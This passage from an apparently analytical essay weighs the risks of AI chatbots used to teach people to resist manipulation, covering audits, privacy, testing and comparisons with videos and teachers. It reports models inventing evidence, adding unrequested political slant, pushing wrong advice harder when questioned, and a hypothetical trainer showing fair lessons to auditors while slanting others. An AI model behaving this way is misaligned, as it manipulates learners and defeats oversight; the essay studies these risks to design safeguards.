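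They also point out that researchers don't control what the chatbot says. In the 2024 trial, the chatbot produced 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that wasn't in the instructions. An inoculation game with a fixed set of choices is much easier to describe and repeat.

Some of these objections have good answers. The effect in the 2024 trial of 2,190 participants was still present two months later, so it was not just short-term. Random assignment also lets conversations differ from person to person without biasing the average effect.

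Their best evidence against simple deference comes from *Just the facts*. In this experiment, 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the dialogue. The effect survived when people knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade them. It disappeared only when the AI gave no counterevidence. If people were merely deferring to a machine, the evidence should have mattered less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also found that the dialogues worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

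This is a strong reply on why beliefs change, but it doesn't show that people judge the evidence well. Costello and colleagues' later experiments suggest that they often don't. The theories people discussed were mostly false, yet chatbots that were allowed to invent evidence raised belief in them about as much as they lowered it. Velez and colleagues also question such trials because they measure the effects of a persuasive conversation but not how often one would happen.

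Wardle and colleagues' main point holds for an AI trainer. A course could do well on a before-and-after test by teaching people to agree with it, so researchers would need to see whether learners check claims for themselves, including the trainer's claims.

### Fixing and publishing the lessons

If every learner gets the same published lessons, outsiders can check them for slanted examples. This approach may lose little, since Linegar and colleagues found no clear advantage for chatbots over articles. But publishing a curriculum doesn't control how a live model presents it. In *JANUS*, the order and wording changed even though the facts stayed the same. To prevent this, the developer would also have to use fixed wording, which would remove much of the reason for using a live AI.

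If learners could see the trainer's instructions, they would know whether the operator had given it an aim. In one political experiment, disclosing such an aim halved a chatbot's influence. But instructions don't fully predict a model's behaviour, and a slant that comes from its training would not appear in them. GPT-4o made its history summaries more liberal without being asked to. In another case, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 were given the same instructions, and Grok 4 promoted conspiracy theories while GPT-5.2 argued against them.

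Using examples from all political sides guards against the most obvious slant. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from Shu and colleagues, who found that framing can move opinions both ways. Equal numbers of examples can mislead if one side uses a tactic far more often, and somebody has to decide what the sides are. Nadia's vote, for example, involves shopkeepers, bus passengers and disabled residents rather than two parties. Harmless examples, like the cartoons in the original inoculation videos, avoid this problem but give people less practice with the arguments they will meet.

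### Independence, privacy and audits

A trainer that warns people about a product should not come from the company that sells it or from a competitor. *JANUS* supports this, because an institution's aim changed the wording without any instruction to mislead. As with independent monitors, separate ownership solves only part of the problem, because a charity might build its trainer on the seller's model and inherit that model's leanings.

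Running the trainer on the learner's own device keeps the record of their mistakes away from the operator. Wardle and colleagues warn that transcripts can identify people even without their names, because people reveal so much about their health and politics. But a private trainer can still give unfair lessons, and it could use the record to steer the learner without sending it anywhere. Some small models may also be less even-handed. In *JANUS*, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a home computer, showed nearly twice the average slant of GPT-5.4. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qwen3 8B did about as well as larger models from the same family.

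Outside audits are promising because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors send the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in the answers. An auditor who only sampled conversations could miss a rare slant. If it appeared in 3.4% of conversations, as basic income did in their study, an auditor who read 20 at random would have an even chance of seeing none. Personalisation makes this harder, because a trainer might give fair lessons to an auditor's blank account and slanted ones to Nadia. Auditors would need to use accounts with realistic histories and read whole courses.

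### Testing learners and ending the course

Testing learners without the AI shows whether they have come to depend on it or become less skilled without it. These tests can also provide the outside feedback that people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed to tell a good adviser from a bad one, but only if someone other than the trainer sets and marks the tests.

A test can also reward learners for adopting the course's slant. If Nadia's test follows the course, calling the newspaper manipulative will count as a correct answer. A better test would include fair messages from the sources the course criticised and manipulative ones from the sources it spared.

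An end date for the course limits how long a learner's trust in the trainer can grow. Over four weeks, users' trust in Velez and colleagues' platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, and it might keep rising with longer use. No experiment has tested whether stopping the lessons reduces a trainer's influence. Skills fade within weeks, so learners still need reminders after the course ends, and an operator could use that need as a reason to keep them enrolled. A short email reminder would refresh the lesson without reopening the conversation. The operator should also delete the learner's record when the course ends.

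### Videos and human teachers

Videos and human teachers can be biased too, but an AI trainer combines risks that they mostly carry separately.

| Risk | Video | Human teacher | AI trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted examples | The same for everyone, so outsiders can check them | Vary by class, but students can compare notes | Can vary by learner, in private |
| Distrust of rival sources | The source can see the criticism and reply | A whole class hears it | One person may hear it |
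| Trust that carries over | Little, as there is no exchange | Can be strong, but with a limited number of students | Can build within days, with any number of people |
| Record of weaknesses | Viewing data at most | Marks and memory | Every answer |
| A new aim from the operator | Requires a new video | Requires the teacher's cooperation | Requires one change to the instructions |

PERIL's video on collective blame made an antisemitic claim seem slightly more credible. Because the lesson was fixed, the researchers could confirm this effect by showing the same video to new people. If an AI trainer had the same effect in one conversation out of fifty, researchers might never notice.

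An AI trainer, unlike a video, can also argue with someone who doubts it. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consultancy BCG in which a language model defended its suggestions more forcefully when people checked them, even when the suggestions were wrong. Learners who question the trainer, as a good course teaches them to, could therefore face more persuasion.

A human teacher can also argue back, and nobody can read a teacher's instructions or replay every lesson. But people may be readier to accept what an AI tells them. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. The human advisers were other participants, so people might have followed a qualified teacher more often. Teachers can also refuse to mislead a class, and an operator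 who wanted to mislead a whole country's students would need many teachers to agree. With AI, the operator could replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't.

Course designers could reduce these risks by giving the AI a smaller role. A video or teacher would explain the tactics, and a chatbot would then openly play the manipulator so that learners could practise. Learners would have no reason to take the chatbot's advice on anything else. A teacher could mark their answers. To test this approach, researchers could have the practice chatbot offer an opinion on an unrelated topic after the last lesson. They could then compare how many learners adopt it with how many adopt the same opinion from an AI that had taught the whole course.
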